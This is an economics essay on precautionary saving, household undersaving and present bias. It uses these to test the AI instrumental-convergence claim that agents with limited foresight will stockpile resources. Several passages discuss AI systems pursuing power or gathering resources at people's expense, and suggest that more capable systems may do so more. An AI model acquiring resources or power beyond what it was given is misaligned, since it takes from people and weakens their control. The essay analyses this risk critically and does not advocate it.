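# Do Computational Limits Make Agents Save Less? Evidence from Household Undersaving and Its Bearing on AI

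## Precautionary saving, bounded agents and the disputed claim

Precautionary saving is the extra saving an agent does because its future income or needs are uncertain. A household does this when it puts money aside in case someone loses a job, and so can a firm, a government or a piece of software that manages a budget. Economists who study precautionary saving usually assume that the saver finds the best plan without error. Real savers are bounded agents, which means their computation, memory, attention or information is too limited to find the best plan. How these limits affect saving is disputed.

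On one view, an agent that cannot foresee its needs has reason to hold resources that serve many different goals, such as money, computing power and access. For example, someone who doesn't know which tool they will want next year is better off keeping cash that could buy any of them. The opposing view is that limited foresight does not make every agent hoard resources, since people have limited foresight and many of them keep very little in reserve.

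### The two claims

The first view has a precedent in Keynes (1937). In *The General Theory of Employment*, he asked why anyone would hold wealth as money, which earns nothing, when practically every other store of wealth yields interest or profit. He answered that the desire to do so is "a barometer of the degree of our distrust of our own calculations" about the future. This is close to the stockpiling claim, but Keynes was explaining the form in which people hold their wealth, and someone can move everything into cash without saving more.

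Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. A person with a preference for flexibility considers a set at least as good as any smaller set inside it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, survey attempts to apply this idea to possibilities that a person does not think of when deciding. They quote Kreps's later suggestion that a "self-aware inability to predict all future contingencies" is reflected in how much flexibility a person wants to preserve. Because money has so many uses, this desire for flexibility could plausibly lead people to save more.

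The claim depends on the word "self-aware". In an example from Dekel and colleagues, an agent can buy an umbrella, keep its money or invest in Haiti, and it thinks only about whether it will rain. The investment pays 10 unless there is a revolution, in which case it loses 100. Suppose the agent never considers a revolution and in effect assumes there won't be one, which is one of several treatments in the survey. It then expects 10 from investing, whether or not it rains, and at most 8 from keeping the money, so it invests. The agent has no reserve because it failed to foresee the risk of revolution. If it had known that it was probably missing something, it might not have invested.

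Writers on AI reach the stockpiling claim differently, through the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful and so tend to pursue them. The article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with an extremely complicated game in which a highly capable player must first choose between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. An onlooker can be fairly confident that the player will choose the first, even with no idea how the rest of the game will go. In this example, it is the onlooker who lacks knowledge, while the player is very good at the game.

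The formal work has the same gap. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) models an agent that has randomly drawn goals and always maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcomes. Tarsney proves that such an agent will almost surely prefer a position that widens what it can bring about in every direction, and will accept some small risk to get there. More money, energy or computing power might put it in that position. Tarsney cautions that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and the theorem doesn't establish which option the agent would prefer in those cases. The theorem also assumes a perfect maximiser, so it can't by itself establish what a bounded agent would do.

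A resource's usefulness also doesn't settle whether an agent will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would serve many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank because he cares about other things too. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that a rational agent with randomly chosen desires tends to favour acts that leave it more choices later, but finds no comparable tendency to acquire resources. He adds that having more options makes deliberation more demanding. This counts against the stockpiling claim, because deliberation is already hard for an agent short of computation.

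The objection from households is that if bounded foresight were enough to produce large reserves, people should have them. But people might hold little for reasons unrelated to their limits, and without those limits they might hold even less. Deciding between these views requires a model of how uncertainty affects saving.

### Why risk raises saving

The simplest model has two periods. An agent receives income y₁ today and y₂ tomorrow, and chooses an amount s to carry over. It picks s to maximise

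u(y₁ − s) + E u(y₂ + s)

where u is the utility of spending and E denotes the average over the possible values of y₂. There is no interest, and the agent cares about both periods equally. At the best s, one more unit of money must be worth the same today as it is on average tomorrow:

u′(y₁ − s) = E u′(y₂ + s)

Marginal utility, u′, is the value of one extra unit of spending. Risk in tomorrow's income can change saving only by changing the average on the right-hand side, and whether it does depends on the shape of u′.

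Suppose first that utility is quadratic, so marginal utility u′ falls linearly as spending rises. A bad draw tomorrow then raises marginal utility by exactly as much as an equally large good draw lowers it. Risk therefore leaves expected marginal utility unchanged and gives the agent no reason to save more, even though the agent dislikes risk.

Now suppose u′ is convex, so that a loss raises marginal utility by more than an equal gain lowers it. Risk then raises average marginal utility, which makes an extra unit carried into tomorrow worth more, and the agent saves until the two sides balance again. Kimball (1989), in *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large*, credits Leland and Sandmo with connecting precautionary saving to this convexity around 1970. He named this property prudence to suggest "the propensity to prepare and forearm oneself", whereas risk aversion is how much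 one dislikes uncertainty. He measures risk aversion by −u″/u′ and prudence by −u‴/u″.

The following example, which later sections reuse, illustrates this with numbers. Income today is 100, and utility is logarithmic, so marginal utility is 1 divided by spending.

If tomorrow's income is certain to be 100, the agent saves 0, because spending is already equal in the two periods.

If tomorrow's income is 50 or 150 with equal chance, the average is still 100. With no saving, an extra unit today is worth 1/100, or 0.0100. Tomorrow it is worth 1/50 in the bad case and 1/150 in the good one, which averages 0.0133. A unit is worth a third more tomorrow than today, so the agent should move some across. Setting the two sides equal gives

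s² + 100s − 1250 = 0

and the positive solution is about 11.2. The agent spends 88.8 today, and tomorrow it will spend either 61.2 or 161.2.

Kimball also measures the size of this effect by the certain loss that would change today's spending as much as the gamble does. He shows that for small risks this loss is roughly prudence times half the variance. With logarithmic utility and an even gamble, the rule is exact and gives a loss of about 22.5 here, so an agent sure of receiving 77.5 tomorrow would also save 11.2 today.

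### The saving level and the response to risk

An agent's saving level is the total amount it saves, for any reason. Its response to risk is how much more it saves when future outcomes become riskier but their average stays the same. Both equal 11.2 for the agent above, but only because it saves nothing when the future is safe.

An impatient agent can respond strongly to risk and still save nothing. Under exponential discounting, an agent weights the future by the same factor for each further period of delay, so it will still want to follow its plans when the time comes. If that factor is 0.75 and the agent can borrow, it borrows 14.3 when tomorrow's income is certain. When tomorrow's income is 50 or 150, an extra unit tomorrow is worth 0.75 × 0.0133, or 0.0100, the same as an extra unit today, so the agent neither borrows nor saves. Risk therefore raises its saving by 14.3, which is more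 than it raises the patient agent's.

An agent can also save without a precautionary motive. A patient agent with quadratic utility whose income will fall from 100 to an average of 50, as it might at retirement, saves 25 to even out its spending. It saves the same amount however risky the later income is.

| Agent | Saves if tomorrow is certain | Saves if tomorrow is 50 above or below its average | Response to risk |
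|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, logarithmic utility | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Impatient (factor 0.75), logarithmic utility | −14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| Patient, quadratic utility, income about to fall | 25 | 25 | 0 |

An observer who sees only bank balances would rank these agents in the wrong order of caution, so the level of an agent's savings is not evidence of how it responds to uncertainty. The stockpiling claim is about this response. It says that uncertainty about future needs makes an agent hold more than it otherwise would. This could be true even though households hold little, if uncertainty raises their reserves and something else lowers them by more. Thin reserves do refute the stronger claim that bounded agents will end up with large stocks.

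A ban on borrowing can also hide an agent's response to risk. Under such a ban, the impatient agent in the table would save 0 in both the safe and the risky case. *Saving and Liquidity Constraints* (Deaton, 1989) solves the many-period version, with fairly impatient consumers who cannot borrow. When each period's income is an independent draw, they hold a buffer stock against bad draws. When income follows a random walk, so that every change is permanent, their best option is to spend all their income. These consumers are optimising, so even agents with no limit on calculation can have empty accounts.

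### Limits on calculation and impatient preferences

The cause of thin reserves matters more than the fact of them. A patient agent that finds it too hard to keep the two possible incomes in mind might plan on their average, 100, and save nothing. The impatient agent facing the same gamble also saves nothing, so nobody could tell them apart from one observation of each. The patient agent is making a mistake by its own standards because its ability to calculate is limited, while the impatient agent has calculated correctly and prefers to spend now.

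The two agents differ in what would change their choices. Work on reasoning with scarce computing resources usually takes bounded optimality as its standard, which *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (2013) applies to a system that tries to maximize expected value with the computation it has. As the available resources approach what the problem requires, such a system's answers approach the ideal ones. So with more time or a better calculator, the averaging agent moves from 0 to 11.2, while the impatient agent stays at 0 because it had no error to correct.

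Impatience and a blurred view of the future are harder to tell apart in practice, because they can produce the same behaviour and real people probably have some of each. A limit on calculation can also lead an agent to save too much. If the overtaxed agent had planned for the worst case instead of the average, it would have saved 25, more than twice the correct amount. Whether a bounded agent saves too little or too much depends on how it simplifies its problem, so neither is true of bounded agents in general.

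Instrumental convergence is attractive because it seems to allow predictions about AI systems whose goals are unknown, and worries about such systems gathering resources at people's expense are based on it. If limited foresight is itself a reason to stockpile, developers should look for stockpiling in limited systems now, and should expect this cause to weaken as the systems get better at planning. If people's limits are instead part of why they save so little, developers should expect stockpiling to increase as planning improves, and a system that keeps small reserves today offers little reassurance about a more capable successor. If human undersaving is mostly a matter of impatience, it is relevant to AI only to the extent that AI systems are impatient too.

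## Whether households save too little, and by what standard

A small reserve isn't necessarily too small. The impatient agent in the earlier table saves nothing against a risky income, which is the correct amount given its preferences. A household undersaves if it holds less than a stated benchmark based on its own long-run interests. Most of the research concerns Americans preparing for retirement, and estimates of the share of households with too little range from about 4% to about half, depending on the benchmark and the year.

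### Two benchmarks

The more familiar benchmark is the replacement rate, a household's income in retirement as a percentage of its income beforehand. Financial planners typically recommend 70% to 85%, according to *Are All Americans Saving 'Optimally' for Retirement?* (Scholz and Seshadri, 2008). The target is below 100% because retired people usually pay less tax, have no working expenses and no longer need to save for retirement. For example, a couple that earned $60,000 a year and aims for 75% needs $45,000. If Social Security, the US public pension, pays them $25,000, their savings and any employer pension have to provide the other $20,000.

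The alternative is the life-cycle model, which extends the earlier two-period calculation to a whole life. The household plans its spending so that an extra dollar is, on average, worth the same in every year after allowing for interest and impatience. Its target wealth at any age is what it would have accumulated by following that plan.

These benchmarks can set different targets for the same household. Scholz and Seshadri imagine two couples who are identical except that one has five children. A standard replacement rate gives both couples the same target because they have the same income. But the parents of five have spent much of their income on the children, so they are used to living on less themselves and need less wealth to maintain their standard of living. Scholz and Seshadri conclude that replacement rates are a poor standard. Their argument depends on the parents not spending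 more on themselves once the children have left, and the evidence on that is mixed.

### An optimal target for every household

Scholz, Seshadri and Khitatrakun (2006), in *Are Americans Saving “Optimally” for Retirement?*, calculated a separate life-cycle target for each of the 6,322 households left in their sample after exclusions. The sample came from the Health and Retirement Study, a national survey that began in 1992 with people born between 1931 and 1941 and their spouses. The households' main earners were almost 56 years old on average.

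The researchers also used Social Security records, which covered 41 years of earnings for most of these people. Two households with the same lifetime income can have very different optimal wealth if one earned its money early and the other late. The researchers statistically estimated the missing earnings histories for the 23% of respondents without records. Excluding people who had refused access to their records barely changed the results.

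The next step was to specify what a household wants. In the model, its utility each year is

n × U(c / n)

where c is the household's spending and n is its size in "equivalent adults", a measure that counts a child as less than an adult and allows for the savings from living together. With A adults and K children, n is (A + 0.7K)^0.7. This comes to 1.62 for a couple alone and 3.30 for a couple with five children, so the larger family has to spend about twice as much to live equally well.

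Scholz and colleagues set the yearly discount factor at 0.96 and the interest rate after inflation at 4%. These nearly cancel (0.96 × 1.04 = 0.998), so a working household in the model wants roughly level spending per equivalent adult. When the five children leave, the couple's total spending should fall by about half. They also gave households a relative risk aversion of 3, compared with 1 for the logarithmic utility used earlier. This doubles prudence at any given level of spending, so the model's households have a strong precautionary motive to save.

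Households have many reasons to be cautious. Their earnings are uncertain while they work, and after retirement they don't know how large their medical bills will be or how long they will live. They can't borrow against future income. Government support guarantees them a minimum level of spending, but a household with assets receives less of it.

The researchers found the best plan by working backwards from age 100, the oldest age in the model, when the household spends everything it has. At 99, for each possible combination of wealth, medical bills and other circumstances, they found the best division between spending now and carrying money over, given what each amount would be worth at 100. They repeated this for 98, 97 and so on, back to the start of working life. This gave them a saving decision for every situation the household might face.

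They then assumed that each household started working life with no assets, and applied the saving rule to its actual earnings year by year until 1992. The household's target is the wealth it would have had by then. The researchers compared this target with the household's actual net worth, meaning its home, business, savings and retirement accounts minus its debts. Net worth excludes Social Security and traditional employer pensions, which pay an income for life. The researchers counted them as future income instead, which reduces the amount the household needs to save.

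Only 15.6% of households had less than their target, and the median shortfall among them was $5,260. The median household had a net worth of $102,600, while the median target was $63,116. Differences in the targets accounted for 86% of the variation in actual wealth. A rule of thumb in which every household saves the same share of its income accounted for only 15.5%, even with the best-fitting share of 14.7%.

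In the lowest tenth by lifetime earnings, 30.4% of households were below target, compared with 5.4% in the highest tenth. But once the researchers accounted for other characteristics, lifetime earnings made no significant difference, while married households were 21.9 percentage points less likely to fall short than single ones.

Scholz and Seshadri later applied the method to 2004 data on Americans born before 1954 and found that only 4% had less than their target. The share was higher among younger households, reaching 10.2% for those born between 1948 and 1953. They describe these results as preliminary because they had not yet checked the underlying data work as thoroughly as they wanted.

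### The National Retirement Risk Index

The pessimistic estimates come largely from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College. In *The National Retirement Risk Index*, Yin, Chen and Munnell (2024) use the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances to estimate that 39% of working-age households are at risk of a lower standard of living in retirement.

Yin and colleagues project each household's income at a retirement age between 62 and 67. They assume the household converts all its assets into an inflation-proof income for life, including the proceeds of a reverse mortgage, which is a loan against the home that the owner doesn't have to repay while living there. They divide the projected income by pre-retirement income to get a replacement rate and compare it with a target for that type of household. A household more than 10% below its target counts as at risk.

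Yin and colleagues' targets are more refined than the planners' 70% to 85%. They come from a model in which households want to consume as much after retirement as before. Both groups of researchers therefore judge households by how well they spread their spending over time, but disagree about what an even spread looks like.

The 39% is the lowest figure since the index began with 2004 data, down from 47% in 2019. Rising house prices account for 5.1 points of the 8-point drop. This makes the improvement fragile, because few retirees take out a reverse mortgage, so Yin and colleagues regard 39% as a lower bound. Among renters, 72% are at risk, compared with 24% of homeowners.

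The high figures don't seem to depend on most details of the calculation. In *Almost Half of Today’s Working Households Are at Risk*, Munnell describes how a colleague spent nine months rebuilding the index with new data and methods, and the results and their pattern over time stayed about the same. But the rebuilt index still assumed level spending in retirement, and that assumption matters a great deal.

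### Why the estimates are so far apart

Munnell, Rutledge and Webb (2015), in *Are Retirees Falling Short?*, compared the two methods for households in their fifties in 2004. The index classified 35% of them as at risk, while Scholz and Seshadri's targets implied that 8% had too little. Munnell and colleagues then added the main life-cycle assumptions to the index one at a time.

| Method | Households in their fifties with too little, 2004 |
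|---|---|
| Original index | 35% |
| Index, with spending that declines during retirement | 24% |
| Index, with that change and lower spending after children leave | 12% |
| Life-cycle targets | 8% |

Spending declines during retirement in the life-cycle model because the household might not live to enjoy money it keeps for later. The model multiplies the discount factor by the chance of surviving. If a single retiree has a 95% chance of surviving the year, then, ignoring medical costs, her best plan multiplies her spending by (0.96 × 1.04 × 0.95)^(1/3), or about 0.98, so she spends nearly 2% less next year than this year. The cuts get larger as her chance of survival falls with age. Munnell and colleagues calculate that a typical household with a plan of this kind needs only 66% of the wealth that the index requires.

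Whether to plan for a leaner old age is largely a matter of preference. Someone who wants to live as well at 85 as at 65 isn't making a mistake, and by her own standard she needs the larger sum. Data on what retirees do can't easily settle the matter. Their spending falls with age, but Munnell and colleagues point out that some of them may have run out of money. On the other hand, Scholz and Seshadri cite research by Love, Palumbo and Smith that found retirees' wealth, converted into a yearly income for their remaining life, tends to rise as they age. That would be surprising if most of them had saved too little.

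The assumption about children is easier to test. In the life-cycle model, parents whose children leave home save the money they used to spend on them. Coe and Webb, in *Children and Household Utility*, found that households' total spending stayed the same after children left, with no evidence that their wealth increased. Their sample was small. A later study by Biggs, Chen and Munnell (2022) found that parents cut their consumption but don't save more, because their income also falls. Parents seem to respond partly by working less, rather than saving as the model predicts. They may value the free time, but Scholz and colleagues' model doesn't count this benefit because it treats working hours as fixed.

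This is a problem for the optimistic finding. The targets for people in their mid-fifties are modest partly because they still have years to save, and in the model they save heavily once their children have left home. A household could be on target in 1992 and still reach retirement with too little if it then saved less than the model calls for.

Scholz and Seshadri's own objection to the index concerns measurement error. The index relies on estimates of each household's lifetime earnings from a single survey. If the estimate is too high for a household that has saved exactly enough, its former standard of living looks higher than it was, and the household appears to be at risk. Errors in the other direction don't offset this, because the index counts households below a threshold. If the errors were large, nearly half of a population of households that had all saved exactly enough could appear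 to be at risk.

The objection is sound in principle, but it can't explain much of the gap for people in their fifties. When Munnell and colleagues changed the two assumptions, 23 of the 27 percentage points disappeared. Measurement error could matter more for younger households, because the index projects their earnings and wealth over decades.

Munnell and colleagues find a simpler fact more convincing than either method. The ratio of wealth to income at each age hardly changed between 1983 and 2013. It should have risen, because people were living longer, Social Security was replacing less of their earnings, and employers were switching from traditional pensions, which the survey doesn't count as wealth, to retirement accounts, which it does. Americans therefore became less prepared for retirement over those thirty years, but the ratio doesn't show whether they ended up with too little,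 since they might have started with more than enough.

### How well the optimistic finding holds up

Scholz and colleagues set the preferences in their model to values similar to those in earlier work, because estimating the best-fitting values would have taken too much computation. They then varied these and other assumptions to see how much the results changed.

| Assumption changed | Households below target | Variation in wealth accounted for |
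|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.6% | 86.0% |
| Discount factor 0.93 (less patient) | 11.9% | 83.6% |
| Discount factor 1 (fully patient) | 21.1% | 87.7% |
| Risk aversion 1.5 | 11.8% | 91.9% |
| Risk aversion 5 | 31.6% | 85.9% |
| Interest rate 7% | 35.9% | 76.7% |
| Longer-lasting earnings shocks | 25.8% | 69.1% |
| Half of home equity unavailable | 38.8% | not given |
| Social Security 25% lower | 37.2% | not given |

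The model's results depend less on the assumed patience of households than on their assumed risk aversion. The patience assumption is open to criticism because assuming impatience lowers the targets, which makes people with little wealth appear to have saved optimally. But even a household that cares about its old age exactly as much as about today has about a four in five chance of meeting its target. Raising risk aversion from 1.5 to 5 nearly triples the share of households that fall short.

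We can't use the close fit between targets and actual wealth to decide which of these values is right, because the fit is almost as good when 31.6% of households fall short as when 15.6% do. It measures whether households with higher targets have more wealth, not whether they have enough. If every household held half of its target, the targets would still account for 100% of the variation. The fit is good evidence that people's wealth responds to their circumstances roughly as the model predicts, but much weaker evidence that they have saved the right amount.

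Retirement dates raise a more serious worry about circularity. The model takes each household's actual or expected retirement date and assumes the household has known it since it started working. Someone who puts off retirement until 70 because she has saved very little will therefore get a low target, as if she had always meant to work that long. She might then count as an optimal saver even though she is working longer to make up for a mistake.

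Many households also had considerably more than their target. Home equity makes up a large part of this surplus, and people who thought they were likely to leave a bequest of at least $100,000 tended to have a larger one. The surplus therefore may not be a sign that people with limited foresight stockpile. Scholz and colleagues say they can't determine whether it reflects bequests, fear of future cuts to Social Security, a flaw in their model or plain error.

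The finding also depends on Social Security, which is worth more to the poorest three tenths of households than their employer pensions and private wealth combined. The median savings target in the poorest tenth is only $2,050, so a household there can have almost no savings and still meet its target. When the researchers simulated cutting Social Security by a quarter, 37.2% of households fell short. Fewer would fall short if people had years of warning, because some of them would save more.

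Households might end up with enough for retirement even if they never plan. Suppose someone earns 100 while working and nothing in retirement, with logarithmic utility, no interest and no impatience. The best plan is to spend 50 in each period. A myopic person would spend all 100 while working and have nothing left for retirement. But if the government takes 50 from him while he works and returns it when he retires, he spends 50 in each period, as a perfect planner would.

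Fadlon and Laibson (2017), in *Paternalism and Pseudo-Rationality*, prove a more general version of this. Their model contains optimisers, myopic people who spend all they can, and passive people who accept whatever saving rate their retirement account starts with. People's tastes also differ in ways the government can't observe. Fadlon and Laibson show that if the government sets compulsory and default saving to maximise total well-being, the average balance between spending while working and spending in retirement is the same as if everyone were an optimiser, whatever the proportions of the three types. Smooth average spending is therefore not evidence that individual households plan well.

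Scholz and colleagues' evidence is harder to explain away because they compared households one by one. Also, the myopic people in Fadlon and Laibson's model have only compulsory savings, whereas the median household in the 1992 survey had $102,600 of its own. But much of that wealth was in homes and retirement accounts, which people often build up through mortgage payments and payroll deductions arranged once and then left alone. A household can accumulate a lot this way without solving anything like the problem the researchers solved. Fadlon and Laibson suggest looking at what happens when an employer changes the default saving rate, since in their model only passive people would change their spending. The evidence from automatic enrolment, discussed later, is of this kind.

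Most Americans born in the 1930s seem to have accumulated a reasonable amount by their fifties, given the public pension they would receive. How they managed it is less clear, and the case that later generations have done the same is weaker.

### Money within reach

All of these estimates concern total wealth, which is of little use in an emergency if the household can't get at it. Consider again the patient agent who saves 11.2 because tomorrow's income will be either 50 or 150. If it puts the money in a pension that it can't draw on until later, it will have to live on 50 in the bad case instead of 61.2. It saves the same amount but has no liquid buffer, or money it can spend at once. Scholz and colleagues' model doesn't capture this problem because all wealth in the model is equally easy to spend.

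The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its October 2025 household survey reports that 59% of adults had faced at least one major unexpected expense in the previous twelve months. The most common was a large vehicle repair or replacement.

The survey's best-known question is how people would pay for an unexpected expense of $400. The Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments* reports that 63% would use cash, savings or a credit card that they would pay off at the next statement. Many of the other 37% have $400 but would rather borrow and keep their cash for something else, and only 12% of all adults said they couldn't pay at all. Asked for the largest expense they could meet right now from savings alone, 70% gave an amount of at least $500, while 18% couldn't cover $100.

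Getting through a job loss requires much more. In the same survey, 55% of adults had set aside enough for three months of expenses, and another 15% could have got through three months by borrowing, selling assets or using other savings. The other 30% couldn't have done so by any of these means. The share with a three-month fund was 47% in 2015, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report on the Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households*. It rose to 59% in 2021, during the pandemic, and has been 54% or 55% since then.

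Three months of expenses is a rule of thumb, and a household without that much saved isn't necessarily undersaving. Only 37% of adults under 30 have such a fund, compared with 71% of those aged 60 or over. Young people who expect their earnings to rise have good reason to save little, and their savings targets in the life-cycle model are very low. The gap by income is even wider. Among people with family incomes of at least $100,000, 75% have a three-month fund, compared with 21% of those with less than $25,000, many of whom may have little left to save.

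In 2009, Lusardi, Schneider and Tufano asked Americans whether they could come up with $2,000 within 30 days by any means, including credit and help from family (*Financially Fragile Households*, 2011). About a quarter said they certainly could not. Another 19% would have had to pawn or sell possessions or take out a payday loan to raise at least part of the money. The survey followed a financial crisis, when savings and credit were under unusual strain, but even in 2025 only half of adults could have met an expense of $2,000 or more from savings right away.

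Many people who lack cash own other assets. In the 2025 survey, 67% of adults had a retirement account or an employer pension and 63% owned a home. This can be sensible, because retirement accounts have tax advantages and a home provides somewhere to live, while cash earns little. But it becomes costly when people suddenly need cash. Over the previous year, 9% of non-retired people who had lost a job cashed out retirement savings, compared with 4% of those who hadn't. So people can save enough in total and still have too little they can easily access, although we can't tell from the size of their cash buffer whether they chose that balance deliberately.

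Better evidence comes from how people prepare for a loss of income they can foresee. Unemployment benefits in the United States end after a fixed number of weeks. A recipient who plans ahead would cut back early and save some money for when the payments end. Even someone who cannot borrow could do this, since it only requires spending less now. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending during Unemployment*, used anonymised bank records and found that recipients' spending dropped by about 12% when the benefits ran out.

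We should expect some drop in spending. A recipient may reasonably hope to find work before the last payment, so reaching that point without a job is bad news. But Ganong and Noel found the drop too large for models in which households plan rationally but can't borrow. Models with myopic households, or with present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to the present over all later dates, fitted the data better. This comes closer than any survey of bank balances to showing undersaving by a household's own standard, because the household had the money a few weeks earlier and would have been better off keeping some of it. The cause is still unclear, because spending would fall in the same way whether people knew the date and couldn't bring themselves to cut back or had never thought about it.

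## Present bias and what it does to saving

A person's preferences can change as a date gets closer. Van de Ven and Weale (2010), in *Modelling myopic responses to policy*, give the example of someone who puts money aside in case they lose their job, then changes their mind and spends it on a holiday. The person may have judged the risk of unemployment correctly both times. Present bias is the explanation that behavioural economists use most, and one of those that fitted Ganong and Noel's data on unemployed households.

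### The beta-delta model

A person with present bias values a stream of utility at

U = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

where u₀ is utility now, u₁ is utility in the next period, and so on. The factor δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor. The factor β, which is below 1 for someone with present bias, reduces the weight of every later period by the same proportion. If β equals 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace it to Phelps and Pollak, who in 1968 used it to describe how much one generation cares about the ones after it. Economists now apply it to a single person at different dates.

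Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 1, and a person can have either 10 units of utility today or 13 tomorrow. Tomorrow's 13 are worth 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 to her now, so she takes the 10. If she chooses between the same two options a year in advance, the earlier one is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the later one is still worth 9.1, so she decides to wait for the 13. But when the year is over, the earlier option is worth 10 again and she changes her mind.

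An impatient person who discounts exponentially never reverses his choice like this. If his δ is 0.7 per day and he has no present bias, he also takes 10 today over 13 tomorrow. A year in advance, both options are worth much less to him, but the earlier one is still worth more by the same proportion, so he plans to take the 10 and later does. The woman with present bias is more patient than he is in one respect, since she is completely patient about any two future dates.

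The test for present bias is whether someone changes her mind when nothing has changed except how soon the options arrive. A change of mind alone doesn't prove it, since, as Ericson and Laibson point out, a twisted ankle is a good reason to give up a plan to exercise.

### The saver with present bias

The earlier example had a saver with logarithmic utility, an income of 100 today, and an income tomorrow of either 50 or 150. With β = 0.7 and δ = 1, the saver's best choice of s satisfies

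1/(100 − s) = 0.7 × ½ × [1/(50 + s) + 1/(150 + s)]

which simplifies to

1.7s² + 200s + 500 = 0

The relevant solution is about −2.6, so the saver borrows 2.6. If tomorrow's income is certain to be 100, the saver borrows 17.6.

| Saver | Saves if tomorrow is certain | Saves if tomorrow is 50 or 150 | Response to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias (β = 1) | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Present bias (β = 0.7) | −17.6 | −2.6 | 15.1 |

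Present bias lowers saving in both cases, but it raises the response to risk from 11.2 to 15.1 (calculated from unrounded amounts), because debt makes a bad outcome worse. After borrowing 17.6, the saver would have only 32.4 to spend in the bad case. At that level of borrowing, risk raises the expected value of an extra unit tomorrow by 58%, compared with 33% for a saver with no debt. The biased saver therefore cuts today's spending by more when risk appears, although the difference is smaller in percentage terms, with a cut of 12.8% for the biased saver and 11.2% for the unbiased saver.

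Maxted, Laibson and Moll (2024), in *Present Bias Amplifies the Household Balance-Sheet Channels of Macroeconomic Policy*, prove a more general result. In their model, "now" lasts only an instant, and households are naive, meaning they expect to have no present bias from the next instant on. Such a household spends a fixed multiple of what an unbiased household with the same income and wealth would spend, unless it has reached its borrowing limit. The multiple is β^(−1/γ), where γ is relative risk aversion. With β = 0.83 and γ = 2, the biased household spends about 10% more. So if a riskier income leads the unbiased household to cut its spending by 5%, the biased household also cuts its spending by 5%.

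So a household in debt may still be responding strongly to risk, unless it has reached its borrowing limit and can spend only its income.

Two periods are not enough to distinguish present bias from plain impatience, because a saver with β = 1 and δ = 0.7 would make exactly the same choices. The two savers differ in what they planned the day before. Today and tomorrow were both in the future then, so the present-biased saver weighted them equally and planned to save 11.2. The impatient saver planned to borrow 2.6 all along.

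The present-biased saver therefore ends up 13.8 short of its own plan. If we take that plan as its long-run interest, it undersaves without making any error of calculation. That standard is open to dispute. Ericson and Laibson list how to judge such choices among the field's unsolved problems, and they prefer the broader term "present-focused" because "bias" assumes that the behaviour is a mistake. Researchers would need separate experiments to find out whether the β they measure in real people partly reflects difficulty in calculating.

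### Wealth and card debt in the same household

Many Americans have a house and a pension while also paying interest on a credit card, although present bias might seem to predict that people will have no wealth at all. Kuchler and Pagel report that more than half of US households with a credit card carry debt from month to month. These households owe almost $13,000 on average, and typical interest rates are well above 10% a year. In *A Debt Puzzle*, Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman (2001) try to reconcile this borrowing with the wealth households accumulate over their lives.

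In the latest version of this research, *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2023) study households that have a credit card and whose head finished high school but has no college degree. Half of those aged 51 to 60 carry card debt, and those who do have an average net worth of 4.65 times the average income for their age. More than 80% of the wealth in the sample is in homes, retirement accounts and vehicles.

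These households look impatient when they borrow but patient when they invest. Adjusted for inflation and the chance of bankruptcy, credit card debt costs them about 11% a year, while Laibson and colleagues assume that illiquid wealth such as a home returns 5%. A household patient enough to accept a 5% return usually shouldn't be willing to borrow at 11%.

A household with present bias can borrow on a credit card while planning to build up wealth. Laibson and colleagues estimate a present-bias factor β of 0.53 and a yearly discount factor δ of 0.99. If such a household puts $100 of spending on a card and owes $111 next year, that debt feels like 0.53 × 0.99 × 111, or about $58, today. If its spending would otherwise be about the same in both years, it borrows. But when it compares next year with the year after, β applies to both and drops out. The household then discounts the later year by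 only 1%, so a 5% return is attractive and it plans to save.

The illiquid asset lets the household keep to this plan. In a good year, the household puts its spare cash into its home, which pays slightly more than a bank account, because it doesn't expect to need the cash soon. When it later wants to spend more than it earns, it has no spare cash left. Taking money out of the home is expensive. In the model, the cost falls from 44% of the amount withdrawn at age 30 to 25% at age 50. The household therefore borrows on its credit card instead. A household aware of its own bias has another reason to invest in the home, because doing so makes the money harder to spend.

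Real retirement accounts have similar barriers. Americans usually pay a 10% penalty on withdrawals made before age 59½, and some employers allow early withdrawals only in cases of hardship. The penalty and the paperwork make it harder to spend savings on impulse.

Van de Ven and Weale added present bias to a simulation of British households for the UK government. Present bias reduced total saving and increased unsecured debt, but the effects were milder when people could lock money away in a pension. The simulated people also retired later to make up some of the shortfall, which supports the earlier worry about how Scholz and colleagues treat retirement dates.

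### Estimates of beta from wealth and debt

Laibson and colleagues estimate β, δ and risk aversion by finding the values that make simulated households best match US survey data from 1995 to 2013. For each set of trial values, they simulate 10,000 households with uncertain incomes, children, credit cards, illiquid wealth and eventually a public pension. They then compare the simulation with the survey on four measures for each of four age groups: the share of households with card debt, the average debt, the wealth of households with debt and the wealth of those without.

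The best fit has β = 0.53 (standard error 0.11), δ = 0.99 and relative risk aversion of 1.9. With β fixed at 1, the best fit has δ = 0.96 and relative risk aversion of 1.5.

| | Survey data | Model with present bias | Exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with card debt, ages 21–30 | 64.0% | 60.5% | 30.9% |
| Share with card debt, ages 51–60 | 50.3% | 47.5% | 25.7% |
| Wealth of those with debt, ages 51–60 (multiple of average income) | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
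| Wealth of those without debt, ages 51–60 (multiple of average income) | 8.1 | 7.5 | 5.4 |

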